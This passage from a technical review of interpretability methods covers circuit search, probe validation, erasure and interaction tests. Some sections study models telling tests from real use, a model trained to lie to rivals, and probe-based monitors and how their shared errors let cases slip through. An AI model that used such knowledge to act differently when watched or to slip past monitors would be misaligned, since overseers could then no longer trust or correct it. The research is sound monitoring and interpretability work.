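Monotonicity also lets researchers look for the smallest circuit by studying which removals break the behaviour. A blocking set is a group of components from which every faithful circuit needs at least one member. Under monotonicity, a group is a blocking set exactly when removing it from the full model makes the model unfaithful, so a researcher can check a group with a single ablation.

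In the example with A, B and C, removing A and B breaks the behaviour, and so does removing A and C. Removing B and C does not, because A remains. The smallest faithful circuit is the smallest set that includes a member of every blocking set, which here is A alone. Likewise, the smallest blocking set is the smallest set that includes a member of every faithful circuit. Ablating one component at a time would have found nothing here, because no single component is necessary.

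Hadad and colleagues turn this duality into a search:

1. Ablate each component alone, then each pair, then each group of three, up to a chosen size. Skip any group that contains a blocking set already found.
2. After each size, calculate the smallest set that includes a member of every blocking set found so far.
3. Test that set. If it is faithful, no smaller circuit exists. If not, go on to larger groups.

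Even if the search stops early, it gives a lower limit on the size of any faithful circuit. Ablating every group of up to three takes at most 4,991 tests for 31 components, but up to 497,784 for 144 heads. Step 2 is the minimum hitting set problem, which is hard, although modern solvers often handle it well.

### Proving faithfulness over a range of inputs

Researchers usually check a circuit's faithfulness on a sample of inputs, but Hadad and colleagues used a verifier, a program that proves statements about a network's output over a continuous range of inputs. They gave the same input to the full model and to a copy reduced to the circuit, and the verifier determined whether any small change to the test images could make the two outputs differ by more than a set tolerance.

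One study ran two versions of the single-pass search on four vision networks. The first removed a component if the circuit still matched the model on the sampled images, while the second removed it only if the verifier proved that the circuit would match over the whole range of inputs.

| Images | Components | Circuit size, sampled | Circuit size, proved | Sampled circuits faithful over the range | Time per proved circuit |
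|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 72 filters | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Airport runways | 8 filters | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

The sampled searches took less than a second each, but more than half of their circuits failed on some input close to the images used to find them. Adding one to three components on average prevented these failures. The comparison is somewhat unfair to sampling because each search used only three images, and a larger sample would probably have produced more robust circuits.

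Circuits were also sensitive to the replacement value. Of those the researchers found with zero or mean ablation, only 33% to 63% stayed faithful when the removed components could take any value from a continuous range.

A further experiment on 50 images of digits required both kinds of proof and compared the searches. Binary search was the fastest but found larger circuits than the single pass. The blocking-set search was the slowest, but it also gave a lower limit on circuit size. Some single-pass circuits matched that limit, which proves that they were as small as possible.

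These networks are tiny compared with language models. The one that recognises digits has 10,479 trained parameters, and GPT-2 XL has about 140,000 times as many. Proving a circuit for the largest set of components took about 41 seconds per component. At that rate, one pass over GPT-2 small's 32,900 edges would take about 16 days, and each proof would be far harder in a larger network. Verifiers can now handle some networks with millions of parameters, but transformers are still a major challenge.

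### Why no fast method can always find the smallest circuit

Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding small circuits in multilayer perceptrons is computationally hard for any method, including future ones. Their proofs, in an accompanying *Appendix* (2025), translate well-known hard problems into questions about circuits.

One of these problems is to decide whether a group of people includes *k* who all know each other. A network can represent this problem with one neuron for each person and one for each pair of acquaintances. A pair's neuron switches on only if the neurons for both people are on. A group of *k* people contains *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs, and the output switches on only if at least that many pair neurons are on.

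A circuit with only *k* person neurons, *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pair neurons, the input and the output can keep the output on only if *k* people all know each other. For *k* = 3, this circuit has eight neurons. A fast way to find small circuits would therefore also solve the problem about acquaintances.

Every connection in this network is positive, so adding neurons can never switch the output off. Because of this monotonicity, a single pass quickly finds a subset-minimal circuit, but finding the smallest circuit is still hard.

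A method counts as fast here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The table shows, for each task, what would follow if a fast method existed.

| Task | Difficulty | A fast method would imply |
|---|---|---|
| Find a faithful circuit within a size limit, for one input | NP-complete | P = NP |
| Do the same for every possible input | Σ₂ᵖ-complete, probably harder still | P = NP |
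| Find a limited number of neurons whose ablation changes the output on one input | NP-complete | P = NP |
| Find a limited number of neurons to patch so that the output matches another input's | NP-complete | P = NP |
| Check that ablating up to a given number of neurons never changes the output on one input | coNP-complete | P = NP |
| Find a quasi-minimal circuit for a given set of inputs | Fast | A fast method exists |

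Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some problems have answers that are quick to check but no fast way to find them. If so, no fast procedure can find the smallest circuit in every network, whether it uses ablation, gradients or learned masks. A fast procedure also can't always get as close to the smallest size as the researcher likes. Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC, which is fast in this sense, is better suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, and that this helps explain why its results contain unnecessary parts and vary with the settings.

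Matching the model on every input is a much stronger requirement than matching it on a sample. Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, gives an example about a model's inputs instead of its components. A classifier of handwritten digits reads 16 blocks of each image. It needs only 11 blocks to give the same answers on 510 held-out images, but 15 to give the same answers on every possible combination of block values.

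The hardness results describe the worst case, and a trained network might have a structure that makes its circuits easier to find. Redundancy could help, for example, because a search is more likely to find one of many faithful circuits. But Adolfi and colleagues point out that those circuits would be competing explanations of the same behaviour. They think the experimental evidence so far counts against the idea that real networks are easy cases. Their proofs apply most directly to searches over individual neurons, including those in a transformer's MLPs. The proofs do not settle whether a fast method can find a subset-minimal circuit of any size when monotonicity does not hold.

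#### What the results assume

The guarantees for binary search, single passes and exhaustive removal come from counting the tests, so they don't depend on any unproved conjecture. *Appendix* lists two conjectures that the hardness results in general depend on. One is that P and NP differ, and the claims about minimum hitting set also depend on it.

The other conjecture, FPT ≠ W[1], concerns problems that might become manageable when some quantity is small. In a network of *n* neurons, trying every group of *k* neurons takes roughly *n*ᵏ tests, which quickly becomes impractical as *k* grows. A better method might confine the rapid growth to a factor that depends only on *k*, so that a larger network would need little extra computation. Adolfi and colleagues prove that, if the conjecture is true, no such method exists for finding small faithful circuits, even in networks with only four layers.

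The Exponential Time Hypothesis is separate from both conjectures. It held that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The results that assume P ≠ NP are unaffected, because a method that solves 3-SAT in less than exponential time can still be slow. The refutation weakens the case for FPT ≠ W[1], which the hypothesis would have implied, but does not disprove it.

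## Can probes serve as the tests?

Ablation and patching need another run of the model for every component or group they test. Probes take much less computation, because one forward pass produces the activations at every layer and the researcher then only has to train a small classifier on each. But the model may not use the information that a probe detects, so a search that relies on probes alone to choose between branches can easily follow the wrong one.

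### From activations to a yes or no

A linear probe gives each activation vector *h* a score:

score = *w* · *h* + *b*

Here *w* is a direction in activation space and *b* is a constant. Training works as follows:

1. Collect prompts with and without the property, and label them.
2. Run the model and save its activations at one layer.
3. Choose *w* and *b* to separate the two groups. Logistic regression adjusts them until the scores predict the labels. A simpler method sets *w* to the difference between the groups' average activations.
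4. Score new prompts, and answer yes if the score is above a threshold.

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) used the simpler method in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* to find out whether Llama-3.3-70B distinguishes tests from ordinary use. They trained 480 probes, one for each of six datasets at each of the model's 80 layers. The one they chose, from layer 23, had an AUROC of 0.816. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen test prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A random direction at the same layer scored 0.517, and prompt length alone scored 0.584. They picked the best layer using the same prompts that produced the 0.816, which probably inflates it a little.

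AUROC can be calculated without a threshold, but one is needed to turn a probe's score into a yes or no. Nguyen and colleagues chose the threshold with the largest gap between the true and false positive rates. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) train probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and they count a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Because of such differences, the same score can count as a yes in one system and a no in another.

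A probe's accuracy at a layer must also be compared with a baseline. If 86% of words carry the same label, a probe with 86% accuracy may have learned nothing. The usual rule is that a property is decodable at a layer if the probe's accuracy on held-out examples is clearly higher than that of always guessing the most common label.

### The first layer where a probe succeeds

To find where a property appears, researchers train a probe at every layer and look for the shallowest layer where the probe works. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) uses the first layer whose probe accuracy is within half a percentage point of the best. Picking the layer with the best accuracy is unreliable when several tie. In a small network trained to count open brackets, probes were perfect at neighbouring layers, and the "best" layer changed between training runs. Deleting the probe's direction reduced the network's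 above-chance accuracy by 12–14% at one of these layers and not at all at the next.

Binary search could find the first of 80 layers where the property is readable with seven probes, but only if the property stays readable in later layers, and it may not. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that in one 49-billion-parameter model, a probe at the last token separated tests from ordinary prompts well in the earliest layers (AUROC about 0.8) and hardly at all afterwards. A binary search that began in the middle would move to later layers, away from the ones where the probe worked. Since one forward pass produces activations at every layer, there is little reason to skip any.

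Information can also be present in a model before the first layer where a probe can read it. For example, if a layer holds two separate yes-or-no values, it determines whether they are equal, but no linear probe can read the answer from that layer. A probe can read it from a later layer that compares the two values.

The layer where a probe is most accurate is not necessarily where the model uses the information. Jiang fine-tuned Pythia-160M to count brackets and found that the probe was most accurate at layer 11, but deleting its direction hurt the model most at layer 7, lowering the model's accuracy by 30 points. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) studied BERT, a model that fills in masked words. Erasing part-of-speech information hurt its predictions most around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could read that information accurately only towards the end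 of the network.

### Four questions, in order

A probe is more useful as the start of a longer procedure:

1. Can a probe decode the property at this layer?
2. Does it do better than a probe trained on a control task, which has meaningless labels?
3. Does erasing the property from the activations change the behaviour?
4. Does inserting the probe's direction produce the behaviour?

#### Decodable beyond a control task

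A flexible probe can learn labels unrelated to the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a fixed, random part of speech, so "ran" might always be labelled an adjective. A probe can only solve this task by memorising the label for each word.

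| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Difference (selectivity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural network is the most accurate probe, but its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo because it does nearly as well on random labels. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

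Control tasks still change conclusions about probes. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports six cases in which a probe seemed to read an object's colour from a model but did no better than its control. In one, the right colour was among the probe's top ten guesses 82% of the time, compared with 88% for the control probe. The control has to account for the shortcut that the probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by reading position alone. The control shuffles the labels within each position, so probes trained on the shuffled labels can use position too. The real probes still score 0.26 to 0.28 AUROC higher on average.

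Failing the control doesn't prove the property is absent. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) finds negative selectivity for two grammatical properties that depend on a word's context. This happens because the control task requires only the word's identity, which is easier for a probe to read than those properties.

Passing it doesn't prove that the probe reads the property it is named after either. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, trained models to report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be reading either one. When the model lied to rivals, one such probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth, meaning it ranked nearly every case backwards. A probe trained on both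 kinds of conversation, with about twice as many training examples, scored 1.000. The truth was still readable, even though the first probe's low score looked like evidence that the model had lost track of it.

#### Erasing the property

Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced, tests whether a model uses the information a probe can detect. The researcher trains a linear probe, removes the directions it found, and repeats this on what remains until no probe beats guessing the most common label. The researcher then checks how well the model does its normal task. Removing the same number of random directions instead, as a control, shows how much damage any such removal would do.

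BERT normally predicts about 94% of words correctly when it can see them. The table gives its accuracy after each removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy before erasure | Words predicted after erasure | Words predicted after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to other words | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
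| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from erasure. For example, probes identified the start of a phrase more accurately than grammatical relations, but erasing the information about phrase starts did no harm.

The first row is weaker evidence than it looks. To erase grammatical relations, the method removed 738 directions from vectors with only 768 dimensions, and removing random directions did nearly as much damage. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer repeated the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) and found that random removal did more damage than the real erasure for two of the three properties they tested. Two newer methods remove only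 about one direction for each label. With one of them, mean projection, erasing grammatical relations lowered word prediction to 79.5%, while random removal left it at 94.0%. BERT does seem to use grammatical relations, but erasing them lowers word prediction by about 15 points rather than 87.

Many studies make the opposite mistake and remove too little. Suppose a layer stores the same value *y* twice, as the vector (*y*, *y*), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that direction leaves (0, *y*), and a new probe can read the second copy perfectly. If the model also uses the second copy, its behaviour doesn't change. Jiang found this pattern in small networks that track a running state, such as whether a sequence has contained an odd number of 1s. In one network, a probe's accuracy was 0.987 before its direction was deleted and 0.988 after the probe was retrained. On two such tasks,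 deleting one direction removed at most 4.9% of the network's above-chance accuracy. Deleting directions repeatedly, as in amnesic probing, removed 78–98% in nine of ten cases, while deleting random directions removed under 4%.

Training a new probe after the erasure shows whether the information is still there in linear form. But a nonlinear copy can survive, and later layers can rebuild the property from it. When Elazar and colleagues erased broad parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points.

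A statistically significant probe score isn't enough to predict that deleting the probed direction will change a model's behaviour. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) looks for directions that predict when a model will flip its answer. Deleting a direction with a probe score of 0.632, clearly better than chance, had no effect. Deleting one at 0.710 also had no effect, but deleting one at 0.778 reduced flips by 4.8 percentage points. Results from three models suggest a trend but are too few to set a cut-off.

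#### Inserting the direction

The last step adds the probe's direction to the activations. Nguyen and colleagues told Llama to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering along the probe's direction recovered less than 5% of the loss. Adding a sentence to the prompt that suggested the model was in real use recovered 83%.

Heidari and colleagues found that steering four models towards the "test" side of a probe made them mention being tested more often, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Without steering, the probe's score barely predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention being tested, with a correlation below 0.19 in all six models they probed. At full strength, the vector they added was as long as a typical activation, so it may have produced a state that ordinary prompts never do, as some patches do. The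 steering result therefore shows that the direction can influence what the models write, but not that it normally does.

#### What the answers imply

| Decodable? | Better than control? | Erasing changes behaviour? | Inserting produces behaviour? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | The cause is open. The model may hold the property in a nonlinear form or at another token. |
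| Yes | No | Not tested | Not tested | The cause is open. The probe may have memorised the labels. |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | The model probably doesn't rely on this direction, provided that a new probe also fails after the erasure. |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | The behaviour needs something that the erasure removed, but the direction isn't enough to produce it. |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | The direction can drive the behaviour. The model may have another route, or the insertion may be unnatural. |
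| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The direction is probably a cause, although it may also carry related properties and other causes may exist. |

A search that stops at the first no from a probe would sometimes rule out a real cause. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies image models that count objects. Patching certain tokens in the middle layers changed the count, although probes could recover little of the count from them. In the final layer, probes could recover the count easily, but patching the same kind of token had no effect.

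*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) gives an example of a direction that a probe can read but the model doesn't seem to rely on. The probe distinguished true premises from false ones with 77% accuracy, but deleting its direction didn't restore the true answer in any of 25 prompts where the model had suppressed it. Deleting a different direction, associated with the false answer, restored it in 11.

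In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), erasure lowered a model's accuracy on medical questions by 3.6 percentage points, but steering along the direction did not correct the model's errors. The study attributes this to the fact that 88% of the signal the probe picked up was also involved in doing the task.

Even a direction that passes every test can be mostly irrelevant to the model's answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) split the direction of a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B into smaller features. Only about 12% of the features that mattered most to the probe were also among the ones that most affected the model's answer. On new statements, deleting these shared features flipped 12.2% of the model's true-or-false answers, compared with 8.5% for the same number of features that mattered only to the probe and 1%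 for random ones. In one sample, nearly all the flips went from "true" to "false", regardless of which was correct, so the features push the model towards an answer without making it more honest.

### Trees and cascades of probes

Researchers can also combine probes so that each answer determines the next test. In a decision tree for deception, for example, the first probe might identify the type of deception, and a specialised probe could then test for it. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single probe for all types improved AUROC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type improved it by 0.108. The larger gain depends on already knowing the type. In a tree, a mistake at the first probe would send the case to the wrong specialised probe.

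A cascade puts a cheap test first and refers only the difficult cases to an expensive one. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) describes itself as the first work to do this with probes and language models for monitoring. The version that Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini has two thresholds:

- If the probe's score is below the lower threshold, the answer is no.
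- If it is above the upper threshold, the answer is yes.
- If it is in between, a language model reads the prompt and decides.

A cascade that ran the probe first and referred 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone. A cascade can also beat Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of its cost. The error bars are wide. The cascade can't correct the probe's confident mistakes, because it doesn't send those prompts to Flash. The probe alone missed 42% of the attacks disguised as stories, twice as many as Flash, and the cascade can catch only the missed attacks that the probe scored above the lower threshold.

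### When two probes make the same mistakes

Suppose that two probes each wrongly flag 10% of honest answers, and a monitor raises an alarm only when both do. If their errors are independent, the monitor wrongly flags 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of honest answers. If the errors coincide, it flags 10%, and the second probe is useless. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for false positive rates *p*₁ and *p*₂:

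joint rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The correlation ρ is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. If each error occurs 10% of the time, both occur together with probability 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

A researcher can measure ρ with labelled examples that neither probe trained on:

1. Take only the examples without the property, such as honest answers.
2. Count how many each probe wrongly flags, and how many both flag.
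3. Put the three rates into the formula and solve for ρ.
4. Do the same for missed cases, using the examples that have the property.

For example, if each probe flags 100 of 1,000 honest answers and both flag 35 of the same ones, ρ is (0.035 − 0.01) / 0.09, or about 0.28. If the errors were independent, both probes would flag only about 10 of the same answers. ρ has to be calculated separately for honest and deceptive answers, because two accurate probes agree on most of a mixed sample by being right. The sample also has to be large. With only 100 honest answers, independent errors would coincide about once, so two or three coincidences would be weak evidence that the errors are correlated.

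Gorbett and colleagues measured the correlation between the errors of pairs of probes on 15 language models, with each probe judging whether the same claims were true. The average correlation was 0.28 for probes based on average activations. Both probes in a pair accepted the same false claim 9.1% of the time, compared with the 5.4% expected if their errors were independent. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both probes accepted a false claim only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. Making the probes more accurate would help more than making them more varied.

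Checking for contradictions can reveal some shared errors without labels. If two probes both accept "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two", they must share an error. On three of the datasets, this check caught only 5–39% of shared errors, because probes often reject the true claim and accept the false one, which is consistent but wrong.

Training on the same examples could cause shared errors, since both probes would pick up the same chance patterns in the sample. Gorbett and colleagues retrained each pair on separate halves of the data. For logistic regression, the correlation fell by only 0.043, and for the other type of probe it didn't fall at all. But any flaw that runs through the whole dataset would still be present in both halves.

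Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, shows how serious such a flaw can be. Researchers usually train probes for evaluation awareness on benchmark questions labelled as tests and chat messages labelled as ordinary use, so a prompt's format always matches its label. Devbunova trained probes this way on Llama-3.1-8B and then rewrote chat messages in the format of a benchmark. At each of five layers, the probe classified 94–95% of the rewritten messages as tests. A majority vote of the five probes would therefore be wrong on at least 90% of these messages, however their errors overlapped.

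All five probes classified every ordinary chat message correctly, so a labelled sample of those messages would not have revealed the problem. The probes made their shared errors only when the format did not match the purpose. Adding mismatched examples to the training data, such as rewritten chat messages and conversational tests, cut the error rate on rewritten messages to between 5% and 7%.

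## How can two branches be tested for independence?

A researcher who discards branch A and continues the search in branch B assumes that B has the same effect whether or not A is present. The researcher can check this by running the model four times on the same prompts: with nothing removed, without A, without B and without either. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* describes trials that use the same layout to study two treatments at once, with patients receiving one treatment, the other, both or neither.

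### The four-run design

Let *Y* be the behaviour metric in each run. The effect of a removal is the amount by which it lowers *Y*, and the interaction is the joint effect minus the two separate effects:

*I*(A, B) = [*Y*(intact) − *Y*(without both)] − [*Y*(intact) − *Y*(without A)] − [*Y*(intact) − *Y*(without B)]

The interaction is also how much B's effect changes when A is removed, which equals how much A's effect changes when B is removed. If it is zero, the branches are independent for that metric, those prompts and that replacement value.

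The table compares an invented additive case with a real one from *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* by Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026). They ablated the MLPs in layers 1 and 2 of GPT-2 small on the greater-than task, in which the model completes a range of years. Each figure is a fall in the metric.

| Removed | Additive example | GPT-2 small, MLPs 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1.0 | 0.374 |
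| B alone | 0.5 | 0.517 |
| Both | 1.5 | 1.107 |
| Interaction | 0 | +0.216 |

Removing MLP 1 has an effect of 0.374 when MLP 2 is present and 0.590 when MLP 2 has already been removed. Adding up the separate effects would therefore miss a fifth of the joint effect.

A positive interaction often means that the components overlap, so each matters more without the other. A negative one often means that one component relies on the other. MLP 0 has negative interactions with each of the next three MLPs, which read its output. (The OR and AND gates described earlier give +1 and −1.)

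The sign of the interaction can mislead when a component works against the behaviour. On the IOI task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating negative name mover 10.7 raises the logit difference by 1.25, but by only 0.62 when S-inhibition head 8.6 is also ablated. The two heads don't overlap, but the interaction is +0.63 because head 10.7 lowers the logit difference less when head 8.6 is absent.

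*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a harder case, from a small transformer that classifies sprays of particles. Ablating two heads in the same layer lowered the metric by 0.732, although their separate effects added up to 2.244. The study interprets this negative interaction as redundancy, but two heads that could replace each other would normally give a positive one. At least one of the heads must lower the metric by 1.122 or more when ablated alone. That is more than the drop from ablating both, so removing the other head must undo some of the damage. Each head's output may be harmful without the other's, even if the two are useful together.

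#### The scale and the strength of the removal

Two branches can be independent on one metric and interact on another. Suppose the model chooses between two names, and removing either branch lowers the logit difference by 2.

| Removed | Logit difference | Probability of the right name |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 98.2% |
| A or B alone | 2 | 88.1% |
| Both | 0 | 50.0% |

The interaction is zero in logits. In probability, the loss is 10.1 points for each branch alone and 48.2 points for both together, so the interaction is 28 points. The same issue arises in medicine. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* notes that when two factors both affect an outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale, or both. A claim that two branches are independent therefore needs to include the scale.

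A weak intervention can make strongly dependent components look independent. *Structure is not mechanism* (2026) measured the interaction between two parts of DNABERT-2, a model trained on DNA sequences, as +2.01 when both parts were fully ablated and +0.05 when they were only partly suppressed.

Averaging over prompts can hide an interaction, just as it can hide a single effect, so the researcher should look at the spread across prompts as well as the mean.

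### Why separate tests can't reveal an interaction

Kadu and colleagues show why single patches may not expose an interaction, even when a researcher runs many of them at different values. Patching an early component makes the later one recompute its output from the change, while patching the later component leaves the early one at its clean value. These tests therefore cover only some of the possible combinations of the two components' values.

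Suppose component A outputs a number *a* and component B outputs *b*. Both are 0 on the clean prompt, and B normally copies A. Here are two rival accounts of the model's score:

- score = *a* + *b*
- score = *a* + *b* + 5*a*(*b* − *a*)

Patching A to 1 makes B output 1 as well, and both formulas give 2. Patching B to 3 leaves A at 0, and both formulas give 3. The extra term is zero whenever only one branch is patched, whatever the value. Only patching both branches together can distinguish the formulas. With A set to 1 and B set to 3, one formula gives 4 and the other gives 14.

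Single patches miss a larger share of the possible behaviour as the number of components grows. Kadu and colleagues consider every formula that multiplies at most three of the components' outputs, counting repeats. If the components are connected linearly, as in the example, single patches give no information about 30% of the dimensions of this class for two components and 71.4% for five.

With real connections, single patches were at least slightly sensitive to the interaction in all 185 runs examined on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models. But in 171 of these runs, patching both places at once made the interaction predicted from the connection over ten times more visible, in mean square. These figures measure how easily an experiment could detect an interaction, and they don't show that the models contain one.

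#### Letting the other branch respond

Removing A may change B's output. The interaction then reflects both how the model combines the two outputs and how A influences what B computes. To isolate how the outputs combine, the researcher can hold B at its clean output while removing A.

Kadu and colleagues used this version when they found that an S-inhibition head and a name mover contribute almost additively. The typical deviation from additivity was small, but in the median run the largest deviation reached 17.4% of the name mover's typical effect. They repeated the test on 24 new prompts from eight other templates, and the deviations stayed within the limits they had set in advance. A comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive because most of those heads' interactions were too close to the computation's rounding error.

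The result doesn't mean the two classes of head are independent in the ordinary sense, because S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend, and holding a name mover's output fixed blocks that influence. Two branches can therefore pass the test with outputs held fixed but fail it when both can respond.

Holding other components fixed can reverse which of two branches has the larger measured effect. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) compared the name movers with their backups on the IOI task. With the rest of the model free to respond, noising the name movers reduced performance by 0.14, and noising the backups reduced it by 0.74. When they averaged over runs that held various later components at their clean values, the reductions were 1.16 and 0.60.

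The free version of the test is relevant for a search that ablates components and lets the rest of the model recompute. The fixed version helps explain an interaction once the search has found it.

### From pairs to larger groups

Three components can interact even if no two of them do. Suppose any one of A, B and C is enough to produce the behaviour. Removing one or two of them has no effect, so all three pairs appear independent, but removing all three destroys the behaviour.

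To find what a group of three adds, start with its joint effect, subtract the effects of the pairs, and add back the single effects, which the pairs counted twice. With *E* for the effect of a removal:

*I*(A, B, C) = *E*(ABC) − *E*(AB) − *E*(AC) − *E*(BC) + *E*(A) + *E*(B) + *E*(C)

In the example this is 1 − 0 − 0 − 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 1. The same alternation of signs, known as inclusion and exclusion, works for a group *T* of any size:

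*I*(*T*) = Σ (−1)^(|*T*| − |*R*|) *E*(*R*)

The sum covers every non-empty subset *R* of *T*, including *T* itself, and |*T*| is the number of components in *T*. The joint effect of a set then equals its members' single effects plus the interactions of every pair, triple and larger group in it.

The number of groups soon becomes unmanageable:

| Components | Pairs | Triples | Runs to measure all pairs | Runs to measure every group |
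|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| 12, one layer of GPT-2 small | 66 | 220 | 79 | 4,096 |
| 26, the IOI circuit | 325 | 2,600 | 352 | 67 million |
| 144, all heads of GPT-2 small | 10,296 | 487,344 | 10,441 | 2 × 10⁴³ |

The usual shortcut is to consider only interactions between pairs of components. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) does this to rank attention heads, and justifies it for models whose interactions among three or more components are weak or mostly redundant. In a test on ten components of DNABERT-2, a model that used only their individual effects explained 58% of the variation in new ablation results, and adding the 45 pair terms raised this to 79%.

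Pair interactions can also add little. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) measured 184 pairs of important neurons in Llama-3.2-3B and 43 pairs in Qwen3-4B. Across prompts, the sum of the pair interactions correlated only weakly with the deficit left after adding up the single-neuron effects (0.20 and 0.18, respectively). The paper concludes that pair interactions are mostly noise and that adding up single effects is a reasonable first approximation. But the deficit could also come from interactions among larger groups or unmeasured pairs.

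*Slaying the Hydra* also describes a method that avoids the enumeration. It gives each head an adjustable score and patches sampled sets of heads, choosing high-scoring heads more often. It then raises the scores of heads whose sets do the most damage when patched. The sets start large, to detect effects that need several heads, and shrink during training. The computation required doesn't grow with the number of candidates, but the method only ranks heads and doesn't measure each interaction separately.

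#### Two branches still need only four runs

To test whether two branches are independent, a researcher can treat each branch as a single unit instead of computing every interaction term separately. This takes four runs, whether the branches contain two heads or 72. The result is the sum of the interaction terms for all groups of heads that have members in both branches.

Interactions of opposite sign can cancel in this sum. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the pair interactions between the S-inhibition heads and 11 other heads in the IOI circuit. All 36 pairs with the previous token, duplicate token and induction heads were negative, and all eight pairs with the negative name movers were positive. For S-inhibition head 8.6, the negative interactions add up to −1.61 and the positive ones to +1.05. If a test put all 11 heads in one branch, the pair terms alone would come to only −0.56.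 A result near zero is therefore good evidence that removing one whole branch leaves the other's total effect unchanged, but weaker evidence about what will happen once the search splits the branches.

### A component and its bypass

Vaidyanathan and colleagues' main result applies the four-run design to a single component and everything that goes around it. In a transformer, every component has a bypass, because the residual stream carries information past it to later layers. For an attention head, the bypass also includes the other heads in its layer. Activation patching already supplies the four runs:

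| | Component clean | Component corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| **Bypass clean** | Clean run | Noising |
| **Bypass corrupted** | Denoising | Corrupted run |

Noising measures the difference between the two runs in the top row, and denoising measures the difference between the two in the bottom row. In the language of causal mediation analysis, denoising gives the pure indirect effect, which is the effect that travels only through the component. The rest is arithmetic:

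noising effect = pure indirect effect + interaction with the bypass

where

interaction = *Y*(clean) − *Y*(noising) − *Y*(denoising) + *Y*(corrupted)

The interaction can be larger than either effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured every head of GPT-2 small on 1,000 IOI prompts, paired with corrupted prompts that contain three unrelated names. The table gives the results for five of the heads, in units of the logit difference.

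| Head | Class | Denoising | Noising | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | +2.575 | +0.294 | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | +1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.214 | +1.236 |
| 5.5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.082 | +1.062 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | −1.249 | +0.365 |
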